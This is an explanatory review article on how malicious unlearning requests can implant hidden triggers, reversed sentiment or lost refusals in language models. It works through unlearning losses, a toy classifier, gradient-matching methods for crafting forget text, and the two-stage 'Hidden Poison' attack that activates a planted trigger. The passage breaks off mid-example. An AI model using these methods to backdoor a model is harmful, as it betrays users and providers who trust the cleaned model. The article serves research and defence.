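# Malicious unlearning requests that implant triggers or biased outputs in language models

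## Removal requests, unlearning methods and what a requester controls

Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular data from a model that has already learned from it. For large language models, this usually means a short round of further training that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The process begins when a requester, who may be a private person, a publisher or a company, submits a removal request asking the model's provider to make it forget some text, a set of records or an entity. The provider then trains the model against a set of examples called the forget set.

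Requesters often choose the text to be unlearned, and sometimes they write it. A malicious requester can pick or craft this text so that the update also installs a response to a hidden trigger phrase, a reversed sentiment, or wrong answers on subjects not mentioned in the request. Much of the research on such attacks concerns image classifiers, and there is little direct evidence on language models.

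### What a removal request contains

*SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), traces the demand for removal largely to privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for the erasure of their personal data when it is no longer necessary, when it was processed unlawfully, or when they have withdrawn consent. Copyright holders also have complaints, and the New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Providers also remove material on their own initiative, such as knowledge that could help somebody develop a biological weapon. In the workflow that the survey describes, a developer releases a model and offers unlearning as a public service. People who suspect that their data was used in training submit requests, and the developer unlearns the data and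 releases an updated model to everyone.

A removal request may list exact training records, such as a customer's own documents, which the provider can in principle look up in its training data. It may instead supply a passage or a set of questions and answers that the requester says the model should no longer know. Or it may contain only a name, and then the provider has to decide what counts as knowledge about the named subject and find or generate text that expresses it.

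It can be hard to decide what a removal request covers. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a request to forget Stephen King, which could refer to his biography, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. A request to forget that Paris is the capital of France leaves open whether the model may still place the Eiffel Tower in the capital. They argue that such requests describe a policy about what the model should output, and that only a precisely listed set of training data defines an unlearning problem. A request that gives only a name also leaves a malicious requester very little text to craft, because the provider supplies the rest.

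### Exact and approximate unlearning

The standard of success is a model that never saw the data. Let $D$ be the training set and $D_f \subseteq D$ the forget set. Write $\Theta'$ for the model after unlearning and $\Theta_R$ for a model trained from scratch on everything in $D$ except $D_f$. In the definition that Yoon and colleagues use, unlearning is exact if

$$\mathrm{Law}(\Theta') = \mathrm{Law}(\Theta_R),$$

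where Law means the probability distribution over resulting models. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, and two runs on the same data end with somewhat different weights. Approximate unlearning relaxes the equality to a tolerance $\tau$ under some chosen measure of distance:

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathrm{Law}(\Theta'),\, \mathrm{Law}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau .$$

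The distance may be between the models' weights or between their behaviour on a set of prompts. One common version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result reveals about any one record. It requires that, for every set of outcomes $S$, the probability that $\Theta'$ falls in $S$ is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability that $\Theta_R$ does, plus a small $\delta$. The same bound must hold with the two models exchanged.

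Retraining from scratch is the obvious exact method. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, note that exact techniques usually still retrain, but on only part of the data. Even this is rarely affordable for a large language model, and *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) still cites the cost of retraining as the reason to use other methods. In practice, providers train the existing weights further. Most such updates have no proven value of $\tau$, so even calling them "approximate" overstates what has been shown. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, reviewed methods up to mid-2026 and concluded that none of the families they covered matches a model retrained without the forget set.

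If a malicious requester invents a passage that was never in the training data, exact unlearning has nothing to leave out, and the retrained model differs from the old one only by chance. But further training computes an update from whatever text it receives, so it changes the weights whether or not the model has seen that text. Exact unlearning still lets the requester choose which genuine records to withdraw, and it offers no protection against someone who arranged the training data in advance with a later withdrawal in mind.

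### The common objective and the main losses

Most methods that change weights share one template. Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, write it as a forget loss plus a weighted retain loss:

$$\min_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[L_f(x,y;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[L_r(x,y;\theta)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for its answer. For plain text, $y$ is the continuation of the text, token by token. The requester's text enters through $D_f$. The retain set $D_r$ contains the examples the provider uses to keep the model's other behaviour unchanged, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters relative to forgetting. In the formulas below, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the current model gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under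 a frozen copy from before unlearning.

Gradient ascent (GA) is ordinary training run backwards:

$$L_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Minimising this loss makes the forget-set answers less and less likely. The loss can keep falling indefinitely because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit.

Gradient difference adds normal training on the retain set:

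$$L_{\mathrm{GD}} = L_{\mathrm{GA}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The model trains away from the forget answers and towards the retain answers in the same step.

GA with a KL term instead compares the model with its former self. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the loss sums it over each position $i$ in the retain answers:

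$$L_{\mathrm{GA+KL}} = L_{\mathrm{GA}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\Big[\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\big)\Big].$$

On retain prompts, the updated model should predict the next word much as the old model did, including where the old model was wrong.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes from a different line of work, the training of assistants on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. For unlearning, the provider pairs the original answer $y$ with a replacement $\tilde y$, such as "I don't know", and marks the replacement as the better one:

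$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde y\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps its argument to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how sharply the loss changes. The loss falls as the replacement becomes more probable relative to the original answer, with both probabilities measured relative to the frozen copy's. Whoever writes $\tilde y$ directly influences what the model outputs, so a provider has good reason not to let anyone else write it.

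Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, obtained their method (NPO) by dropping the preferred answer from DPO and keeping only the rejected one:

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This too makes forget-set answers less likely, but it slows down as they become rare. The gradient of NPO equals that of GA with each example multiplied by a weight

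$$W_\theta(x,y) = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^\beta}.$$

At the start, the two probabilities are equal and the weight is 1. With $\beta = 1$, once an answer is a hundred times less likely than it was at the start, the weight is about 0.02, so the example contributes about a fiftieth of what it would under GA. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO reduces to GA.

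The brake in negative preference optimization (NPO) addresses a failure of gradient ascent (GA), which keeps pushing the weights with nearly constant force even after the model has forgotten an example. Zhang and colleagues proved for a simple logistic model that the weights drift in proportion to the number of steps under GA, but only logarithmically under NPO. In their tests on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictitious authors, GA alone soon reduced the language model's general performance to zero and its output to gibberish. Even with a retain loss added, a GA model answered a question about an author's full name by repeating a meaningless fragment. An NPO model with the same retain loss answered in a fluent sentence with a false name.

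Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published in 2024 together with a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, ignores the model's answers and works on its internal activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it reads. Let $h_\theta(x_t)$ be the activation vector at one chosen layer for the $t$-th word piece of text $x$, let $u$ be a random vector of length one that stays fixed throughout, and let $c$ be a scale factor. Then

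$$L_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_t \big\|h_\theta(x_t) - c\,u\big\|^2\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_t \big\|h_\theta(x_t) - h_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The first term pushes activations on forget text towards a meaningless target vector, and the second keeps activations on retain text where they were. Later variants set the target vector differently.

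Researchers disagree about what these losses achieve. The *SoK* of Ren and colleagues classifies GA and NPO as methods intended to remove knowledge, and RMU and trained refusals as methods intended only to suppress it, but acknowledges growing doubt about whether GA removes anything. Yoon and colleagues classify both GA and NPO as suppression methods because neither guarantees a model that matches a retrained one. This second view currently has more support, including from Shankar and colleagues, who found that gradient ascent does not retrace the original training and leaves the underlying representations largely intact. A provider that uses any of these six losses should expect the model's behaviour to change but much of the old knowledge to remain.

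### Backdoors, triggers and two neighbouring harms

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For an image classifier, the trigger may be a small patch in the corner of an image. For a language model, it may be a word, a phrase or a style of writing. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary tests tend to miss the backdoor. Backdoors usually come from poisoning, the insertion of malicious examples into training data, but an unlearning update can also introduce them.

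Researchers report the strength of such attacks as an attack success rate (ASR):

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{target inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted}}{\text{all target inputs}}.$$

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of target inputs that produce the result the attacker wants, but each paper chooses its own target inputs and defines that result for itself. For a backdoor, the target inputs are normally prompts that contain the trigger, while for an attack that flips answers they may be questions on one subject. One experiment may count only an exact phrase as success, and another may count any wrong answer. An ASR of 90 per cent in one paper can therefore describe a much weaker attack than 60 per cent in another.

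An implanted behaviour here means a specific behaviour that the attacker chose. Malicious removal requests can also cause two related harms in language models. One is a general loss of ability. Ren and colleagues raised the frequency of common, harmless words in the forget text, and the unlearned model then responded to normal prompts containing those words as if it did not know the answer. The other is a loss of refusals. In *Refusal Is Not an Option* (2025), Song, Kim and colleagues used legitimate-looking requests that raised a LLaMA model's harmfulness scores by an average factor of 11 across four unlearning methods.

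### What an attacker may control

In the experiments on loss of ability, the requester supplies the forget text but does not control the unlearning algorithm, and the provider may filter the text beforehand or repair the model afterwards. Other experiments give the requester either more control or less, so readers need to know what the requester controlled to interpret the results.

Liu and colleagues distinguish three roles in an unlearning service: contributing training data, submitting removal requests, and using the model. One person can hold all three roles, and an attacker with more roles can usually do more. Shankar and colleagues define three levels of access to the model. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read outputs. A gray-box attacker also knows structural facts, such as the model family or that a certain unlearning procedure ran. A white-box attacker has full access,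 including the weights. The table combines these roles and access levels. Filing a request requires no access to the model, so where the table covers tailoring a request to a model, it lists the access an attacker would need to predict the request's effect.

| What the attacker controls | What has to be true first | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Which of their own training records to delete | The attacker contributed genuine records and may withdraw some of them | None to file the request. To predict the effect of each deletion, the attacker needs repeated queries, the weights, or a substitute model trained on similar data |
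| Altered records | The provider accepts an edited copy in place of the original | None for simple edits, such as the added common words of Ren and colleagues. Edits computed from gradients need the weights or a similar open model |
| Invented text | The provider accepts text without checking that it was in the training data | Black-box access is enough to collect a model's own refusals and submit them, as Song and colleagues did. Text computed from gradients needs more |
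| A name only | The provider accepts the requester's standing to ask | None, and the attacker has the least influence, because the provider finds or writes the forget text |
| Training data poisoned earlier | The attacker's examples reached the training set and survived filtering, and a later request removes some of them | None at the time of the request. Black-box access lets the attacker test the trigger afterwards |
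| The whole unlearning run | The attacker is the provider, works for it, or publishes an altered copy of an open model | White-box access, together with the choice of forget set, retain set and loss |

Anyone can get white-box access to an open-weight model by downloading it. They can compute gradients on a private copy, then send the resulting text to a provider that runs the same model as a service. This requester has the original weights but cannot choose the provider's loss, its retain set or when it stops training. An experiment that gives the attacker all of those choices belongs in the last row, even if its forget text looks like something the public might send.

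The last row also differs in who the attacker is. The three roles that Liu and colleagues describe all belong to people outside the provider, whereas the attacker in this row controls the whole run and needs no removal request. The victims are people who later download or use the model and trust that somebody has cleaned it. Success in this setting shows that an unlearning update can carry a backdoor, but not that an outsider could plant one by submitting a removal request.

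For the attack in the row on earlier poisoning, the attacker needs patience and a route into the training data. The request that completes the attack can be entirely truthful, since it names real records that the requester contributed. A provider that checks whether text was in the training set would catch much invented text but would accept this request.

### What providers do with requests in late 2026

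There is no publicly documented case of a provider changing a deployed language model's weights because a member of the public submitted text for removal. The large providers do accept removal requests, and their forms show what a requester can send.

OpenAI asks people requesting removal for the personal details at issue, links to the ChatGPT conversations where they appeared, detailed reasons and proof of identity, according to its help page *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. Staff weigh each request against freedom of expression and the public interest. If OpenAI agrees, the information should stop appearing in ChatGPT's responses, but the page does not explain how OpenAI does this. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* also describes the removal as being "from model outputs". OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* adds that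 the company may be unable to fulfil a request when it cannot verify the relevant information.

Anthropic asks for similar material, including screenshots, the prompt that produced the response and the web addresses cited in it. The company warns that its ability to find one person's data in its training material is limited because it does not link incidental personal data there to particular people. Anthropic's *Model training notice* recognises a right to deletion, subject to exceptions, and says that the complexity of the models may make it impossible to correct false statements about a person. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lets people object to the processing of their data or ask Google to correct inaccurate personal data in responses, using either a help-centre form or a menu under the response. Mistral AI's *How can I exercise my GDPR rights* lists erasure and objection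 among the available rights and asks requesters to be as specific as possible about the data.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not mention changing a model's weights when they describe removal requests. Reports about their practice suggest they use other tools. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* reported that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever certain names came up, even in the middle of a conversation, which looks like a filter around the model rather than unlearning. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism* describes a case in which OpenAI declined to correct false data about a man, saying it could not do so without affecting ChatGPT's ability to filter out all information about him. When an Anthropic user withdraws permission to train on their chats, future collection stops, but according to BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats*,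 the withdrawal does not affect earlier training runs.

This evidence doesn't rule out weight changes. A provider could run a small unlearning update without announcing it, or delete a person's data from its corpus and train the next model without it, which would be delayed exact unlearning. But public evidence suggests that an ordinary requester submits little more than a name and some chat links, which is close to the table's name-only row, and that services that accept free text and train on it exist mainly in research papers.

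Outsiders' text does change model weights through one commercial route, fine-tuning services, which let a paying customer train a version of a provider's model on their own examples. Song and colleagues sent their attack through OpenAI's service and raised the harmfulness score of GPT-4o, then one of the company's main models, by a factor of 2.21. Such an attack changes only the version returned to that customer, whereas the kind of unlearning service that researchers assume would release the updated model to every user.

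## How removing text can install a behaviour

An unlearning update changes weights that the model also uses for inputs outside the forget set, so it can make some answers to unrelated prompts less likely and others more likely. The size and direction of each change depend on how much the forget text and the other prompt rely on the same weights. A malicious requester with a copy of the model can estimate these changes in advance and use the estimate to choose which text to submit for removal.

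### The effect of one ascent step

Gradient ascent (GA) is the simplest case. Let $L_F$ be the ordinary training loss on the forget set, which is high when the model gives the forget-set answers a low probability. Its gradient $g_F$ is a list with one number per weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. A GA step of size $\eta$ moves the weights along this gradient:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, g_F .$$

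Now take any other prompt, pair it with any answer, and call the pair $T$. Let $L_T$ be the training loss on that pair and $g_T$ its gradient. For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L_T(\theta') - L_T(\theta) \;\approx\; \eta\,\langle g_F,\, g_T\rangle .$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Confess What You Know* to predict which knowledge a GA update will damage in a language model.

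If the inner product is positive, the update raises the loss on $T$ and makes its answer less likely, which is ordinary collateral forgetting. If it is zero, the answer stays about as likely. If it is negative, the loss on $T$ falls and the model becomes more likely to give that answer, even though nobody trained it to.

The formula holds even if the answer in $T$ is false and the model has never produced it. An attacker can choose as $T$ a prompt containing a trigger, paired with the output they want, and then look for forget text that makes the inner product strongly negative. When the provider runs gradient ascent on that text, it moves the weights in the same direction as normal fine-tuning on $T$ would, so in effect it trains the model slightly on an example that appears nowhere in the request.

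Other unlearning losses work the same way, with their gradients in place of $g_F$. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compares objectives for language models using a measure it defines as the "G-effect", the dot product of an unlearning objective's gradient and the gradient of a performance measure. Negative preference optimization (NPO) starts with the same gradient as GA, so the prediction for its first step is the same.

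### A toy sentiment classifier

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a model with three weights. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration.

A classifier predicts whether a product review is positive. Its inputs are the words "delivery", "terrible" and "kettle", each recorded as 1 if present in the review and 0 if absent. Their weights are $(-0.5, -1.5, 0)$. The classifier adds up the weights of the words present and applies the function $\sigma$ to the total to get the probability of "positive".

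A requester asks the provider to forget a review that contains "delivery" and "terrible", encoded as $(1, 1, 0)$ and labelled negative. The requester actually wants the classifier to classify as positive a review that contains "delivery" and "kettle", encoded as $(1, 0, 1)$.

In this kind of model, the gradient of the loss on a review $x$ is $(p - y)\,x$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of "positive" and $y$ is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. The forget review has $p = 0.12$, so its gradient is $0.12 \times (1, 1, 0)$. One ascent step of size 5 adds about 0.6 to the weights for "delivery" and "terrible" and doesn't change the weight for "kettle", so the new weights are about $(0.10, -0.90, 0)$.

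| Words in the review | Features | Probability of "positive" before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "delivery", "terrible" (forget example) | (1, 1, 0) | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| "delivery", "kettle" (target) | (1, 0, 1) | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| "delivery" | (1, 0, 0) | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| "terrible" | (0, 1, 0) | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| "kettle" | (0, 0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The target's score crosses the halfway mark, so the classifier now labels it positive. The score of the review containing only "kettle" does not change, because that review shares no words with the forget review.

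The formula predicts this fairly well. With the label the attacker wants, the target's gradient is $(0.38 - 1) \times (1, 0, 1)$, and its inner product with the forget gradient is $0.12 \times (-0.62) \times 1 \approx -0.074$, where the factor of 1 comes from the single shared word. Multiplying by the step size gives a predicted fall of 0.37 in the target's loss. The actual fall is 0.33, because the formula is a linear approximation to a curved loss.

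In this example, the update moves a review containing only "delivery" exactly as far as the target, so it has tied no behaviour to the word "kettle". Finding forget text that installs a proper backdoor is much harder, because its gradient must affect the features that the trigger adds and largely cancel out on everything else.

### Gradient matching

The usual method for this search comes from data poisoning. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) developed gradient matching to attack image classifiers. The attacker slightly alters a small share of the training images, leaving their labels correct, to make the trained model misclassify one particular image. To find these alterations directly, the attacker would have to work backwards through the victim's entire training run, which is not feasible for a deep network.

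Geiping and colleagues replaced the full problem with a calculation at a single point. They took one trained model, held its weights fixed, and adjusted the altered images until their combined gradient $g_P$ pointed the same way as $g_T$, the gradient of the target image with the wrong label. They minimised

$$\mathcal{B} = 1 - \frac{\langle g_T,\, g_P\rangle}{\|g_T\|\,\|g_P\|},$$

where the fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $\mathcal{B}$ is zero when they point in the same direction. A victim who trains normally on the altered images then also trains towards the wrong label. In one test, Geiping and colleagues altered 0.05 per cent of the images in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, and moved no pixel value by more than 8. The attack succeeded on newly trained networks 80 per cent of the time.

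A poisoning victim runs gradient descent on the attacker's data, while a provider unlearning with gradient ascent (GA) runs ascent on it, so the attacker now wants $g_F$ and $g_T$ to point in opposite directions. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this form of gradient matching to language models that write out their reasoning.

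An attacker's ability to match the gradients depends heavily on whether they can alter the text. A requester who can only withdraw genuine records must either include or exclude each one. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to pick 10 records from 1,000, and the requester cannot move gradually from one selection to another. Chen and colleagues make the search gradual by letting each record count fractionally while it runs. But even a perfect search can only combine the gradients that the records already have, so it cannot find a suitable selection if none of those gradients points in the right direction.

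Altering the text changes the gradients themselves, which gives an attacker many more directions to choose from. Words are discrete, so the attacker has to swap them piece by piece and cannot adjust them as finely as pixels. Chen and colleagues still found that altered text worked better than selection, which they attributed to the larger search space.

In image classifiers, unlearning altered images can do far more damage than unlearning genuine ones. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, gave an outside requester full access to the model and knowledge of the unlearning algorithm, and measured general loss of accuracy. After GA on ten altered images, accuracy on the retain set fell by an average of 91 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Among 3,000 random selections of ten genuine images, the worst produced an error rate of 31 per cent on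 the retain set, against an average of 4 per cent. With 100 images, the alterations still reduced accuracy by 92 points on average, while the worst genuine selection left an error rate of only 1.1 per cent. A guided search would probably find more damaging selections of genuine images than random draws did, but they would have to be much more damaging to match the altered images.

Huang and colleagues also proved a result for a linear classifier that shows why small alterations add up. The weight vector in their model is the sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label of $+1$ or $-1$. Subtracting a genuine example from this sum removes it exactly, leaving the same model as retraining without it. But if the requester shifts each forget example slightly, in the direction of the weight vector for a label of $+1$ and in the opposite direction for $-1$, each subtraction also removes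 a little of everything the model has learned. With $n$ training examples and shifts of length $\varepsilon$, a forget set on the order of $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon$ examples can reverse the weight vector, and the model then misclassifies every example in the retain set. The requester needs only the model's weights and the forget examples. The theorem assumes random inputs in very high dimension and does not cover neural networks.

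### What a retain loss blocks and what it leaves free

Providers add a retain loss to limit these side effects. With ordinary training on the retain set as the extra term, one step becomes $\theta' = \theta + \eta\,(g_F - \lambda g_R)$, where $g_R$ is the gradient of the retain loss. The predicted change on the target becomes

$$L_T(\theta') - L_T(\theta) \;\approx\; \eta\,\langle g_F, g_T\rangle \;-\; \eta\lambda\,\langle g_R, g_T\rangle .$$

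The retain term works against the attack only if $\langle g_R, g_T\rangle$ is negative, meaning that training on the retain examples makes the attacker's chosen answer less likely. If those examples share nothing relevant with the target, the product is close to zero and the retain term does little to prevent the induced shift.

The toy classifier shows both outcomes. With $\lambda = 1$ and a retain set containing one negative review whose only word is "terrible", the same step still raises the target's probability of "positive" to 0.52, because the retain review shares no words with the target. The forget review's probability of "negative" falls from 0.88 to only 0.85, compared with 0.69 without the retain loss. The retain loss therefore undoes most of the forgetting but does not reduce the induced shift. If the retain set instead contains a negative review whose only word is "delivery",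 the target's probability of "positive" drops to 0.14, which blocks the attack but overshoots.

In longer runs too, a combination of weight changes adds nothing to the retain loss if it leaves the model's outputs on the retain prompts unchanged. A provider can fill the retain set with general text and questions on neighbouring subjects, but it cannot include a trigger it does not know about.

Retain sets still offer some protection against an attacker. A retain example also protects other prompts that rely on the same weights, including many that nobody thought to list, so a broad and varied retain set leaves less room for a hidden change. An attacker can respond by adding a similar constraint to their own search. When Huang and colleagues targeted one class of images and kept the accuracy loss on the other classes below 10 points, accuracy on the targeted class fell by 17 to 94 points, depending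 on the class and the size of the forget set.

Retain losses also have the least effect at the start of unlearning. The model already fits its retain examples well, so their gradient is small. With a KL term, the gradient is exactly zero before the first step because the model and its frozen copy are still identical. Either loss starts to counteract changes to the model only after the weights have moved.

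*Unlearn and Burn* reports that neither kind of retain loss stopped its attack, and that the largest drops in accuracy on the retain set were still between 89 and 97 points. But each forget set fitted into a single batch and the experiments made one pass over the data, which the paper says amounts to a single step. The retain losses could therefore have had almost no effect, so the result is weak evidence about whether they would stop the attack when a provider unlearns over dozens or hundreds of steps.

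### Why the prediction weakens in practice

An attacker computes the inner product at the original weights, and the provider then moves away from them. Over $K$ small steps, the change in the target's loss is roughly a sum:

$$L_T(\theta_K) - L_T(\theta_0) \;\approx\; \eta \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\langle g_F(\theta_k),\, g_T(\theta_k)\big\rangle .$$

Gradient matching at the original weights optimises only the first term. The later terms may keep the same sign, shrink or reverse. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* likewise treats its G-effect as valid only while the weights stay close to their starting values. Kim and colleagues also treat the formula as a guide to the sign and relative order of effects after one step, and they recompute it at every step of a run.

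The forecast is inaccurate even for the toy classifier. If the second ascent step moved the weights as far as the first, the target would reach 0.67 after two steps. It actually reaches 0.84, because GA takes larger steps as the classifier's confidence in the forget review's label falls. The error helps the attacker here, but in a larger model it could help or hinder the attack.

Geiping and colleagues proved that the attacker's loss falls at every step if the two gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough given the curvature of the loss. They regarded continued alignment as their strongest assumption, since they enforced it at only one set of weights. In their experiment, however, the average alignment stayed positive throughout a poisoned network's training. An unlearning run is usually much shorter than training from scratch, which gives the alignment less time to decay.

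Large networks add two difficulties. The toy model's features are fixed, so the overlap between two reviews never changes, but in a neural network each layer computes the features that the next layer uses, and every update changes them. Most fine-tuning of language models also uses optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately, so the weights do not move exactly along the gradient.

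An attacker who lacks the provider's weights has to use a substitute model, which can make the attack much weaker. Huang and colleagues built altered forget sets on one image classifier and submitted them to another of the same design. Accuracy on the retain set fell by an average of 48 points for 10 images, 12 points for 50 and under 4 points for 100. Geiping and colleagues saw a similar loss between designs. On a benchmark with tighter limits on the alterations, poison made on one type of network succeeded 45 per cent of the time against the same type and 8 per cent against a quite different one. Attackers can recover part of this loss by building the poison on several types at once, which raised success against the different type to 35 per cent.

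Pooling dilutes the attacker's text further. Suppose that a provider combines the attacker's examples $A$ with other people's examples $O$ in one forget set $F$, and averages the loss over all of them. Following the way Kim and colleagues split the effect of a mixed forget set, the first-order change on the target is

$$\eta\left(\frac{|A|}{|F|}\,\langle g_A, g_T\rangle + \frac{|O|}{|F|}\,\langle g_O, g_T\rangle\right).$$

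If an attacker supplies 10 of the 200 examples to be forgotten, those 10 get a twentieth of the weight they would have alone. This can weaken the attack by less than a factor of twenty, because other people's requests won't necessarily counteract it, text with an unusually large gradient has more influence, and a provider may run more steps to forget a larger pool.

### Spillover without an attacker

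An honest request can also change how the model behaves on subjects the request doesn't cover. Kim and colleagues ran GA on a language model that had learned ten question-and-answer pairs about each of 20 fictitious authors from the TOFU benchmark. One request covered five of the ten pairs for each author. Another covered the same five plus five more that the model had never learned, as might happen when someone lists personal details without knowing which ones the model has learned.

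After 60 steps, the model had forgotten the memorised pairs about equally well in both runs, with the average probability of their answers down to 0.31 and 0.29. But the probability of correct answers about other authors fell from 0.995 to 0.66 under the narrower request and to 0.41 under the broader one. Kim and colleagues measured the inner products and found that the never-learned text overlapped far more with the retain set than the memorised text did. They argue that the model has no specific memory of the never-learned text to remove, so the gradient from that text disturbs general abilities. The size of the gradient may also contribute, since gradients tend to be large for answers the model gives a low probability.

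The damage also affected unrelated subjects almost as much as related ones. Under the narrower request, the five memorised pairs it left out fell to 0.62, only slightly lower than answers about different people. A provider that checks only closely related subjects after an update could therefore miss most of the damage.

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, trace such failures to statistical dependence between the forget set and the retain set. They begin with a forget set drawn at random from the training data. A model retrained without those examples should do about as well on them as on any new data. If $\mathrm{Acc}_F$ is its accuracy on the forget set and $\mathrm{Acc}_T$ its accuracy on test data, then

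$$P\big(|\mathrm{Acc}_T - \mathrm{Acc}_F| \ge \epsilon\big) \;\le\; 2\exp\!\big(-2|F|\,\epsilon^2\big).$$

When a model is retrained without a random forget set of 1,000 examples, the chance that its accuracy on that set differs from its accuracy on test data by five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3 per cent. Gradient ascent that pushes accuracy on the forget set far below test accuracy therefore moves the model away from the retrained one. It also lowers test accuracy, because the two sets resemble each other.

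Adding descent on the retain set doesn't necessarily help. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues analysed logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, a model from the same family as the toy classifier. In the extreme case, every example supports the same single weight. The retained examples then carry all the information that the forgotten ones did, so retraining restores the original weight, about 1.75 when the penalty is 0.1. Combining descent on the retain set with ascent on the forget set gives a weight of zero because the two terms cancel, which erases a pattern that the remaining data fully support. They also proved that, for a range of forget-set sizes, the combined method's solution and the retrained one lie on opposite sides of the original model. In those cases, even the first step moves away from the retrained solution, so leaving the model unchanged would be better than stopping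 early.

Later fine-tuning on the retain set may not repair the harm. In an example with a two-weight model, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues removed 2 of 14 data points. A model retrained without them classified 11 of the remaining 12 correctly. Combining gradient descent and ascent instead produced a model that got only 10 right and left it in a local minimum that further training on the retained data could not escape.

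Their experiments on image classifiers fit this account. They compared 100 unlearned networks with 100 retrained ones and found that most settings of GA, with or without descent on the retain set, either left the network close to its original state or badly damaged it. Results were worst when the forget set was concentrated along the directions that most influence the network's predictions. The proofs cover only very small models, and Mavrothalassitis and colleagues don't establish which kinds of dependence do the most harm. Kim and colleagues' measurements are more direct evidence for language models.

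Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, describe a related dependence between entities such as people and brands. A language model can store two entities in overlapping internal representations even when they have no obvious connection, so removing one can damage what the model knows about the other. Even a requester who can supply only names therefore has some influence, through the choice of names. Li and colleagues point out that an ordinary user can cause the same harm by accident. A provider that finds a shift in the model's behaviour after an update therefore cannot tell from the shift alone whether the requester intended it.

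## Requests that switch on a trigger planted in earlier training

A requester who contributed to the training data can prepare an attack long before filing any request. The attacker adds poisoned examples, which train the model to respond to a trigger, along with camouflage samples, which train it to ignore that trigger. A model trained on both behaves normally and passes the provider's tests. Later the attacker asks the provider to remove the camouflage samples, and once the provider does so, the trigger begins to work.

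*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) introduced this two-stage attack and tested it on image classifiers. One advantage over ordinary poisoning, which takes effect as soon as the model is released, is that the attacker can choose when the attack takes effect. In the paper's example, a social media platform uses a filter to block indecent pictures. An attacker prepares the filter to let through one compromising picture of a politician once the platform processes a removal request, then files that request shortly before an election.

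### Why exact retraining completes the attack

In an invented example, a provider trains a sentiment classifier on 1,000 genuine reviews, none of which mentions a kettle. An attacker contributes 20 negative reviews containing the word "kettle", with 5 falsely labeled "positive" and 15 labeled correctly.

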